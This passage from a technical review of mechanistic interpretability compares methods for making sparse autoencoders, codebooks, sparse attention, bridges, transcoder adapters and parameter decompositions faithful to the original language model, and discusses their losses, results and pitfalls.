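$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta + \delta) \approx \mathrm{MSE}(\theta) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\theta + \delta) \approx \mathrm{KL}(\theta) + g^\top \delta .$$

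The first small steps therefore reduce the KL while barely raising the squared error. In a toy case with one adjustable number $s$, the MSE is $2(1+s^2)$ and the KL is $0.01(1-s)^2$. Moving $s$ from 0 to 0.2 raises the MSE by 4 per cent but cuts the KL by 36 per cent.

Keeping the MSE in the loss stops the activation error from growing much further than this, as it did in the SAE that Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone. He describes the mixture as more effective than KL alone, but in his comparison it improved only the activation error, and the predictions were equally good. Still, if adding the MSE doesn't make predictions worse, there is little reason to leave it out.

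These results weaken one argument for end-to-end training. Braun and colleagues took the smaller cross-entropy increase with end-to-end SAEs as a sign that local SAEs were learning the wrong features. If 25 million tokens at a low learning rate can close the gap, much of it probably came from small errors in how the SAE detects and combines its features rather than from the choice of features. The argument may still hold for GPT-2 small. At layer 6, training on outputs cut the cross-entropy increase by more than 55 per cent at equal L0, which is above the top of Karvonen's range. He did not test the short phase there.

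Google has since used the method in a large release, *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models on activations, then fine-tuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's loss that adds a setting for the weight of the KL relative to the MSE.

### Gains that overlap

Karvonen also tried to correct the SAE's errors without changing the SAE. One way is to train low-rank adapters inside the language model. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, so it can act along only a few directions. Another way is to add a small linear layer after the SAE,

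$$y = \hat a + U V \hat a,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices and $UV$ starts at zero, so that the layer does nothing at first. He also tried a tiny two-layer network in place of $UV$.

Each of the two small additions gave about 60 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE. Adapters in every layer of the language model came close to the full improvement, while adapters only in the layers after the SAE did much worse. But when Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained one of the small additions on top, the predictions barely improved further.

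Karvonen then limited the change to the SAE itself to rank 2, so that it could act along only two directions in each weight matrix. This captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide, so the rank-2 change requires training at most about 270,000 numbers instead of 300 million. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

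The failure to add up is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The SAE's decoder can absorb the linear layer completely:

$$(I + UV)(D^\top z + b_d) = (D^\top + UVD^\top)\,z + (I + UV)\,b_d .$$

The right-hand side is another SAE decoder with a low-rank change to its weights, so fine-tuning the SAE can do anything the linear layer can. If fine-tuning has already found a good solution, adding the layer can't help much, however many errors the SAE had.

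Even when two corrections are unrelated, their combined gain can be less than the sum of their separate gains if the possible improvement is limited. Suppose an SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.10 nats, and no adjustment can bring that increase below 0.07 with 80 active features. Two corrections that each gain 0.02 alone can then gain at most 0.03 together. If fine-tuning alone reaches the limit, later corrections won't help.

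The rank-2 result is better evidence, because it shows that a very simple change is enough for much of the gain. But a low-rank change does not necessarily correct a single error. A rank-2 change to the decoder moves every reconstruction within one fixed plane, while a rank-2 change to the encoder can alter which features become active on any token. The approximation $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 e^\top F e$ suggests another explanation, in which $F$ gives most of its weight to a few directions and repairing the errors along them recovers most of the KL. The cause would then be that squared error treats all directions alike, as Braun and colleagues argue, and the error along each direction could have a different origin.

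Reconstructions may also be too close to the mean. When the decoder is the best linear one for the features it receives, its errors are uncorrelated with its reconstructions, so the reconstructions vary less than the activations do. With such a decoder, an SAE that leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained produces reconstructions that are typically only about 89 per cent as far from the mean as the activations are. This happens even in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty to shrink their features.

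Delisle and Tan (2026) describe a more specific candidate in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Some language models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put most of the variance along one direction. On the tokens with these values, TopK SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active features for that direction. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the models where the direction dominated, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44 per cent, a gain similar in size to Karvonen's.

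The dominant direction held 93 per cent of the variance in the middle of Pythia-160M, so it could explain part of the gain there. It is a poor explanation for the rank-2 result, which comes from Gemma-2-2B. In that model the direction held 78 per cent of the variance, and removing it reduced the error on the rest of the activation by less than 5 per cent.

Several experiments could distinguish these explanations. The simplest is to use the KL to train only a single factor that stretches every reconstruction away from the mean. If that recovers half of the gain, the main problem is the length of the reconstructions. To test Delisle and Tan's explanation, a researcher could train SAEs with the dominant direction removed and then run the short KL phase. If the direction is the cause, the KL phase should help much less than usual on Pythia-160M.

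Testing for a common error requires two corrections that are each too weak to reach the limit alone, such as a rank-1 change to the SAE and a rank-1 adapter in a later layer. If each recovers 20 per cent of the gain, they are fixing different errors if together they recover nearly 40 per cent, and probably the same one if together they still recover about 20. Repeating the rank-2 fine-tuning on SAEs with different random seeds would show whether the error depends on the particular SAE. If squared-error training makes the same mistake every time, the decoder changes should lie in nearly the same plane, and a plane learned from one SAE should also improve another.

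## The view that the model may be changed to suit the component

Karvonen's short phase corrects the SAE and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Another option is to keep the component fixed and retrain the model around it. A network can usually compute almost the same predictions in many ways, and ordinary training does not favor the ones people can follow. If small changes to the weights let the model make the same predictions through a sparse component, the changed model should be easier to study. A consistency loss or a cap on the task loss can keep it close to the original.

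### Low-rank adapters around a fixed SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark start from a finished SAE and freeze it. They also freeze every weight of the original model, and add low-rank adapters to the weight matrices in the attention and MLP modules. For a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$, an adapter changes the output from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + ABx .$$

Suppose $W$ is 2,304 by 2,304, matching the width of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, and the adapter has rank 64. Then $B$ reduces $x$ to 64 numbers and $A$ expands them back to 2,304. The adapter has about 295,000 trainable parameters, compared with 5.3 million parameters in $W$. One of the two matrices usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

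Training changes only $A$ and $B$, to reduce the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE inserted. The loss has no other term, so there is no balance weight to choose.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the Gemma Scope SAEs, training on only 15 million tokens for each. The adapters removed between 30 and 55 per cent of the cross-entropy increase, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Higher ranks reliably gave a lower final loss, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped. Results varied little by layer, though they were slightly better in the middle layers. The percentage removed was largest for narrow dictionaries, for larger models (up to 27 billion parameters) and for "lower sparsities", which seems to mean a lower L0. Chen and colleagues suggest that these SAEs improved more because they started with a larger cross-entropy increase. That would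 explain a larger reduction in nats, but it doesn't by itself explain a larger percentage.

Most of the repair happens in the layer right after the SAE. Adapters in that layer alone achieved 88 per cent of the reduction achieved by adapters in all the layers after the SAE.

For the comparison with end-to-end training, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features at layer 12 of two models. They saved each SAE after each tenth of its training and, for each saved version, fitted rank-64 adapters in all layers of the model. The times below are the hours needed to reach a given cross-entropy with the SAE inserted.

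| Model | Cross-entropy | TopK SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 | 20 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 | 10 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 | 2 times |

On Gemma the adapted SAE takes 12 hours for either target, presumably because the first saved version already meets both once the adapters are added. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the target. On Llama the adapted SAE's advantage shrinks as the target gets harder. Only the end-to-end SAE got below 2.70, reaching 2.67 after 213 hours. Chen and colleagues say the end-to-end SAEs may not have converged after more than a week, and that they did not tune the learning rate.

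These speed-ups are a reason to avoid full end-to-end training, but they don't favour changing the model over changing the SAE, because Karvonen's short phase takes about as little compute and did slightly better in his tests.

The adapters look more valuable when the model contains several SAEs at once. Researchers need several to trace how a feature in one layer affects a feature in another, but the SAEs' errors compound. With three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adapters cut the cross-entropy from 3.55 nats to 2.45, which is lower than with a single SAE and no adapters. With seven SAEs, they cut it from 7.83 to 2.78. Earlier work on tracing features avoided the problem by adding each SAE's reconstruction error back in, which leaves part of the activation unlabelled at every SAE.

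### The sparsity loophole

The Gemma Scope SAEs have no fixed number of active features. Each feature has a threshold, and a function called JumpReLU sets the feature's strength to zero if it falls below that threshold. Karvonen points out that adapters placed before such an SAE can "cheat" by making it less sparse.

An adapter can make more features active because it changes the activation that the SAE receives. Suppose three features have thresholds of 1.0 and strengths of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.85, so that only the first is active. If an adapter makes the activation 20 per cent larger, then, ignoring biases, the strengths become 1.8, 1.08 and 1.02, and all three features are active. The SAE now passes on more information and the KL falls, but the loss has no term for the number of active features. The researcher would see better agreement with the original model and might miss that the description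 had become three times as long.

Chen and colleagues close the loophole by putting adapters only after a JumpReLU SAE. This also leaves the SAE's input unchanged, so every feature has the same strength on every token as before and the existing labels still apply. The drawback is that later layers receive only the SAE's output, so an adapter there can make up for lost information only if that information can be inferred from the remaining features. This is probably why Karvonen found adapters in the later layers much less effective than fine-tuning the SAE.

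A TopK SAE always has $K$ active features, so adapters can go anywhere in the model without affecting L0, but adapters in layers before the SAE can change which $K$ features are active on a token. A feature that responded to legal language in the original model may respond to something else in the adapted model, so someone has to check the labels again.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) had already gone much further by putting components at every layer and retraining the whole model together with them.

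Their component holds a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, 10,000 of them in most experiments. It finds the $k$ codes most similar in direction to the activation and passes on their sum:

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. A code is either on or off, whereas an SAE feature also has a strength. This makes the bottleneck very tight. Eight codes out of 10,000 can carry 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for an activation of 1,024 numbers stored at the usual 16 bits each.

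The training loss is the sum of the task loss and an activation reconstruction loss, weighted equally. No term compares the predictions with the original model's. The reconstruction loss doesn't keep the model close to the original either, because its target is the retrained model's own activation, and its gradient changes only the codes.

Tamkin and colleagues retrained a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Without codebooks, the retrained model predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly. With a codebook on every attention head and $k = 8$, it predicted 46.7 per cent correctly, about the same as an ordinary retrained model with 160 million parameters. With $k = 64$, it predicted 48.4 per cent correctly.

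They also tested how much depended on changing the model. The table gives next-token accuracy, in per cent, with codebooks on the attention heads.

| What they trained | Children's stories, 1 layer | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks and original model together | 57.9 | 46.2 |
| Codebooks and a randomly initialised model together | 55.7 | 38.5 |
| Codebooks only, on the full loss | 47.1 | 31.2 |
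| Codebooks only, on reconstruction | 51.7 | 28.4 |

The frozen model did seven points worse on Wikipedia than one that started from random weights. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each version thoroughly, but a gap of this size suggests that much of the original's computation can't pass through such a narrow bottleneck at 24 consecutive layers. The retrained model must have found other ways to do some of it. A method's success is weaker evidence of how the original worked when more of that success comes from changing the model.

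### Removing attention edges

Draye and colleagues aim to make the routing of information between positions in the text readable, without inserting a dictionary. In ordinary attention, softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero, so each token receives some information from all the tokens before it. A circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out a task, can then involve a very large number of edges.

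To remove an edge completely, they multiply its attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1. Attention already computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position that reads and a key vector $k_j$ for the position it reads from. The same two vectors set the probability that the gate is open:

$$A_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ with probability } \ \sigma(q_i^\top k_j), \qquad \text{expected edges} = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j),$$

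where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The count of open gates jumps in whole steps, but the expected count is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it. A standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, lets the gradient pass through the random draws as well. The trained weights fit the new layer without alteration. The gates upset the predictions at first, but the model recovers within a small number of steps.

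Training then removes as many edges as it can while keeping the task loss under the cap described earlier. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent. The GPT-2 sequences were 64 tokens long, which allows 2,080 edges per head, so each GPT-2 head kept four or five on average.

Draye and colleagues measured circuits by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on an altered version that calls for a different answer, then replaced one head's activation with its value from the altered prompt and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They ranked the heads by this drop and counted how many they had to keep, with all others frozen, to preserve 90 per cent of that preference. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original 61. Across the other tasks and both models,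 the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The reduction in edges is partly automatic, because a model that keeps only 0.22 per cent of its edges has few to include. The reduction in heads is more informative but much smaller.

They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how each completed the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". In the original, more than forty heads were needed to reach the same share. Computing the graph of these influences took minutes for the sparse model instead of hours, which may matter more than any of the ratios to a researcher with limited time.

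### What an unchanged loss can hide

A cap on the task loss constrains only the average loss, so a retrained model can meet it while becoming much worse on part of the text. Suppose half of the evaluation text is news and half is code, and the original model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 in both. A retrained model that gives it 0.8 in news and 0.3125 in code has the same average cross-entropy, 0.693 nats.

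Further training can also hide the damage that the component does. In Tamkin and colleagues' model of children's stories, adding codebooks to the attention heads raised the loss by 0.09 nats, but the extra training lowered it by more. The loss was 1.82 before any change, 1.66 after retraining with codebooks, and 1.57 after retraining without them. Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 for 1.2 million steps on short sequences, so the small rise in its loss may also understate the harm done by the missing edges. A fairer test compares the sparse model with an ordinary one that has had the same extra training. Draye and colleagues did this in a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, where the sparse and ordinary versions scored 91.9 and 91.8 per cent on one long-text retrieval task and 92.2 and 92.5 per cent on another.

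Tamkin and colleagues' experiments on an artificial language show that a model can become much worse at following the language's rules with only a small rise in loss. The language consists of 100 two-digit states, and only ten states may follow any given one. The model they examined most closely, with one code active in each codebook, had a loss of 1.27, compared with 1.18 for the original, and its next-token accuracy was only one point lower. Yet when it generated sequences, 63.7 per cent of its transitions were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original. Although this model broke the rules far more often, the codes that explained it were easy to read. They picked out single states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best individual neurons.

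The KL distillation loss that Draye and colleagues add gives some protection here, but it doesn't penalize changes inside the network that leave its output the same. In the original GPT-2, the later layers put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In the sparse model, this share falls to about zero from layer 5 onwards. Anyone who used the sparse model to study this pattern in the original would wrongly conclude that it hardly exists.

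### Which model the explanation describes

Tamkin and colleagues concede that their method interprets "a new network rather than the original one". This is the main objection to all three methods, and their defenders have given two quite different replies.

Chen and colleagues reply that a researcher who inserts an SAE is already studying a modified model. Their adapters bring its predictions closer to the original's, so people who already use SAEs get a more faithful model. Over 500,000 tokens, the adapters also moved the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original's, although the training loss doesn't include these activations. This is useful evidence because in Braun and colleagues' SAEs, training on KL alone moved later activations further from the original's.

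In one of their results, the adapters raised the loss on 37 per cent of tokens, which looks bad for this reply but is hard to interpret. Agreement with the original model may not have got worse on all of those tokens. If the SAE had made a true token more likely than the original did, moving back towards the original would raise the loss on that token. The KL for each token would show where agreement got worse.

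A more serious weakness is that the adapters make the original model's predictions harder to recover. With an SAE alone, a researcher can add the reconstruction error to the SAE's output and recover the original prediction exactly, so the error contains everything the SAE leaves unexplained. After adaptation this no longer works, because the later layers have changed too. The researcher also has to switch off the adapters, whose contribution is a second unlabelled part of the explanation.

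Draye and colleagues do not claim to preserve the original model's circuits. They argue that dense models spread their behaviour over too many parts to follow, and that the purpose of the training is to reorganise the computation. Barez and colleagues accordingly list the method under interpretability by design, along with networks built to be readable from the start. This argument is sound if people then use the changed model in place of the original, because the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. The changed model can also be slower. Adding codebooks to every attention head cut the 410-million-parameter model's generation speed by about half, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

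There is partial evidence on how much of the original GPT-2 survives in the sparse model. On two tasks, the two models shared 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads. That overlap is well above chance only if the lists of heads were short, because GPT-2 has 144 heads, and two random selections of 14 would share about 10 per cent while two of 60 would share about 42 per cent. For individual edges, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. An explanation based on particular edges in the sparse model therefore mostly describes that model rather than the original.

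A defender who wants to make claims about the original model could, for example, remove the component, keep the changed weights, and measure the KL divergence from the original. A large value would mean that the training had altered the model itself and not just adapted it to the component's output. Chen and colleagues ran a coarse version of this check using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Without the SAE, the adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0 per cent and the original 49.3, while the adapted 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.8 and the original 70.0. These differences are small, but two models can get similar scores while giving different answers.

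Another check is to repeat the retraining with different random seeds. If each run produces a different small circuit for the same task, at most one of them can match the original model's circuit.

The most direct check is to test a circuit from the changed model in the original. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when all activations outside it come from an altered prompt. The nine copying heads are very unlikely to be sufficient in the original GPT-2, where copying needed 61 heads. They could still be important there. If so, removing them should hurt copying far more than removing nine other heads from the same layers.

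## The view that outputs must match under swaps and ablations too

Removing part of a network, or swapping it for the corresponding part of another network, can reveal differences that don't show up in an ordinary forward pass. Researchers usually do this after training to test an explanation. Some now include it in the training loss, so that the modified model must reproduce the original's predictions even when some of its parts are missing or come from the original.

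The argument for this view is that an intact model's output constrains its parts very little. Suppose the original has two layers, one that doubles a number and one that triples it, and a readable copy triples first and then doubles. Both turn 5 into 30 and agree on every other number, so no loss on the final output can distinguish them. Swapping layers between them reveals the difference, because 5 becomes 45 when the copy's first layer feeds the original's second, and 20 when the original's first layer feeds the copy's second.

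A single SAE can't exchange functions with another component in this way, because all the layers around it are unchanged from the original model. The problem arises when many layers have their own components, as in Tamkin and colleagues' codebook models. Components trained together on one final output may divide the computation in any way that gives the right output, and the loss is no lower when they divide it as the original model does.

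The remedy is to average the consistency loss over many versions of the network:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_s).$$

Here $s$ is one way of assembling the network, and $q_s$ is the resulting network's prediction. The ordinary consistency loss uses only one $s$, the intact modified model. If each of $L$ layers can come from either model, there are $2^L$ mixtures, or more than 268 million for a 28-layer model, so training has to sample from them.

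### Bridging losses

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, proposed sampling the mixtures that switch between models once. In their main experiments at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero; in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. Circuits found in a sparse model trained from scratch explain only that model, so to explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it and linked the two with translators called bridges.

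A bridge precedes every attention and MLP module. Its encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activation at point $i$ to an activation for the sparse model, and its decoder $g_i$ maps sparse activations to dense ones. The encoder keeps only the largest values, so a bridge resembles an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own activations.

The sparse model trains on a task loss, and the bridges on the error of their translations relative to the size of the activations. Two bridging losses then cover runs that start in one model and finish in the other:

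$$L_{\mathrm{d}\to\mathrm{s}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, R^{\mathrm s}_i(f_i(h^{\mathrm d}_i))\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{s}\to\mathrm{d}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, R^{\mathrm d}_i(g_i(h^{\mathrm s}_i))\big).$$

Here $h^{\mathrm d}_i$ and $h^{\mathrm s}_i$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, and $R^{\mathrm d}_i$ and $R^{\mathrm s}_i$ are the rest of each model from that point to the output. The target is always $p$, the dense model's ordinary prediction. In the toy example, these are the runs that gave 45 and 20.

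Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all $2^L$ mixtures, and they call the bridging losses a first-order approximation to doing so. In a 28-layer model, only 54 mixtures switch exactly once between layers.

Agreement on all of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. Take a three-layer original whose activations have two slots. It passes a value along in the first slot, keeps the second at zero, and outputs the first. A copy could work like this:

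1. Its first layer passes the value along in the first slot and also puts a tiny marker in the second.
2. If the marker is present, its middle layer clears it and passes the value along as usual. If the marker is missing, the middle layer moves the value to the second slot.
3. Its last layer outputs the sum of the two slots.

Seven of the eight mixtures give the right output, including all four that switch once between the original and the copy. The eighth takes only its middle layer from the copy and outputs zero. An activation reconstruction loss barely penalizes the copy, because the tiny marker is the only error when the copy is intact. The example is contrived, but it shows why replacing a single middle layer is a useful test of a model trained with bridging losses.

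Gao and colleagues tested their bridges on a dense model with four layers. In a sparse model of the same depth, they found a channel (one number in the activation) whose value depends on whether a Python string opened with a single or a double quote. They measured the difference in its value between the two cases, translated that difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. As they strengthened this change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

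These are two hand-picked cases, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. The results show that a readable distinction in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

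### Transcoder adapters

Bridging takes much less compute when the two models already share most of their weights. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used bridging to study what fine-tuning had changed. The original model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, on 800,000 samples from its larger reasoning model R1.

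The modified model keeps the original's attention modules and embeddings. At each of the 28 layers, the base model's MLP takes the place of the original's, and a transcoder $T$ with 8,192 features runs beside it to supply the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x).$$

Training updates only the transcoders. They can be very sparse because they don't have to describe the whole MLP, but the base model's computation stays as opaque as before.

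| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output KL | Difference between the intact modified model's predictions and the original's | 1 |
| Bridging, modified to original | The same difference when the original's later layers finish the modified model's run | 1 |
| Bridging, original to modified | The same difference when the modified model's later layers finish the original's run | 1 |
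| Activation reconstruction | Squared error at every layer, divided by the activation's squared length | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | Feature strengths, multiplied by the length of each feature's decoder vector | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

No bridge is needed because the two models' activations have the same width and nearly the same meaning. There is also no task loss. Hu and colleagues trained five sets of adapters with different sparsity weights, each on 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens).

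Computing both bridging terms at every layer would add the equivalent of 27 forward runs to each training step. Hu and colleagues instead pick one layer at random on each step and switch models there, which adds about one run on average. Their formula sums over all 28 layers, but a single random layer estimates the average. Unless the code multiplies the result by 28, the bridging terms have 28 times less influence relative to the other terms than they do in the formula.

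Hu and colleagues compared their results with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is a hybrid, the modified model without its adapters, which shows how much the original's attention and embeddings achieve alone. For the upper one, they fine-tuned all the hybrid's MLP weights to match the original's predictions, without requiring anything to be readable. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which each model's top prediction differs from the original's, and the percentage of benchmark answers that broke down into repetition.

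| Model | Top prediction differs | Answers that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2 | – |
| Hybrid | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Original | 0 | 0.2 |

L0 here is an average per layer, so an L0 of 0.1 means about three active features per token in the whole network. That is enough to close about three quarters of the gap between the hybrid and the fine-tuned version, and an L0 of 10 closes nearly all of it. Part of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the training data, because another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the transcripts.

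On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added to the base model. Their answers were about as long as the original's, from around 4,000 tokens on one benchmark to 13,000 on another. At a 9.2 per cent error rate, the two models' top predictions differ at more than 300 positions in a 4,000-token answer. Most of these differences must be harmless, or accuracy would be far lower. But some errors build up over long answers. On AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, about 27 per cent of answers broke down with the two sparsest sets of adapters. Hu and colleagues cut these answers off where they broke down and still looked for a solution in what remained, so the reported accuracy is slightly too high.

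They then swapped layers in a set of adapters with an L0 of 1.4. They replaced the original's first $k$ layers, its last $k$ layers or a single layer with the modified model's, and measured the KL from the original's predictions. The KL was always lower than when all the layers came from the modified model. If the later adapters had learned to undo errors made by the earlier ones, some of these swaps should have raised the KL more than using the adapters everywhere.

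Replacing the first or last $k$ layers gives exactly the mixtures that the bridging losses trained on. Replacing one layer in the middle requires two switches, which training never included, so the good results there are more convincing. Those results rule out the kind of failure shown in the three-layer example, at least for one layer at a time.

Hu and colleagues also trained adapters without the bridging losses. The activation error stayed very low, but the KL under swaps rose, most when the modified model supplied the final layers. Those layers had trained only on activations from earlier adapters, so they may have come to depend on small errors that the original's activations lack. The KL can rise while the activation error stays low because squared error doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to an error.

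The method has been tried on only one pair of models, and it doesn't explain changes to attention. The hybrid shows that those changes don't produce the reasoning behaviour by themselves, but they could still be necessary for it.

### Removing pieces of the weights

Swapping layers can't reveal whether the parts inside a layer do separate jobs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, test this by removing small pieces of the weights during training. Most of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, and they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It rewrites each weight matrix of the original as a sum,

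$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. The remainder $\Delta$ covers whatever the pieces miss. When nothing is ablated, the pieces and $\Delta$ sum to the original weights, so the ordinary consistency loss is zero for any choice of pieces, and all the useful information about outputs has to come from ablations.

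A second network gives every piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, and one with an importance of 0 should be removable, in whole or in part, without changing the prediction. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and compares the masked model's predictions with the original's. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0.

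Bushnaq and colleagues show why a simpler test, removing all the unimportant pieces and checking the output once, isn't enough. For each training input, one could invent a separate piece that produces the right output on that input, and mark it as important only there. The pieces would pass the test perfectly, although they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the original works. Requiring the output to match no matter which unimportant pieces are kept rules this out, because the pieces invented for other inputs would interfere.

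This danger is real because the network that assigns importance reads the original's activations at all the weight matrices, which give it nearly all the information needed to work out the original's prediction. The sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. A network that large could probably encode an answer in its selection of pieces if the loss allowed it.

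Nobody can check every combination, so the method trains on some masks with random $r_c$ and others for which it searches for the most damaging $r_c$, using gradient ascent on the KL. Each training step takes three ascent steps, and the next batch starts from the resulting values. An earlier version trained only on random masks, and a search could then find masks that made the predictions worse than chance.

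The full loss has five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL from the original under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL from the original under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Important pieces on each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
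| Remainder | Squared size of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The importance term sums $|g_c|^p$. Training lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a plain count of important pieces. But a count alone can favour pieces that combine two unrelated jobs, because splitting such a piece never makes the count smaller. The frequency term therefore multiplies each piece's total by $\log_2(1 + \text{total})$, which grows slowly with the total. A piece that is important on eight tokens adds about 25 to this term, while two pieces that are important on four tokens each add about 19 together.

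This works only if the two jobs occur on different tokens. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses them at every position of every prompt.

The total loss is a poor measure of such a run because the weights in the table let one term dominate it. The final total was 24.6, and about 24.0 of it came from the tiny remainder multiplied by ten million. The two KL terms together contributed about 0.4.

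### What the decomposition reproduces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were still in use at the end, and an average of 205 were important on each token.

They report the cross-entropy on new text and a less common measure, the pretraining compute recovered. This is the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's. If the original model reached that loss a quarter of the way through training, the decomposition has recovered 25 per cent of the compute. The figures below leave out $\Delta$.

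| Pieces in place | Validation loss | Compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Because loss falls very slowly late in training, an increase of only 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing almost 18 per cent of the training compute. The measure is useful because small increases in cross-entropy can look less important than they are. But it slightly overstates the decomposition's quality, because the original's learning rate was still high a quarter of the way through training. A model trained for only that long, with the learning rate lowered by the end, would probably have reached a better loss.

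The rows with an importance threshold matter most to someone explaining a particular prediction, since the explanation would list only the important pieces. Keeping only those pieces lowers the geometric mean probability of the true token by 21 to 27 per cent. Random masks lower it less, presumably because they keep the supposedly unimportant pieces at about half strength on average. Those pieces must therefore contribute something together, even if each contributes little.

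Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the results in these rows by training on them. They chose not to, because the importance network could then learn the cheat described above. The measure stays useful because it isn't part of the loss, which is a good answer to the worry about Goodhart's law raised earlier for end-to-end SAEs.

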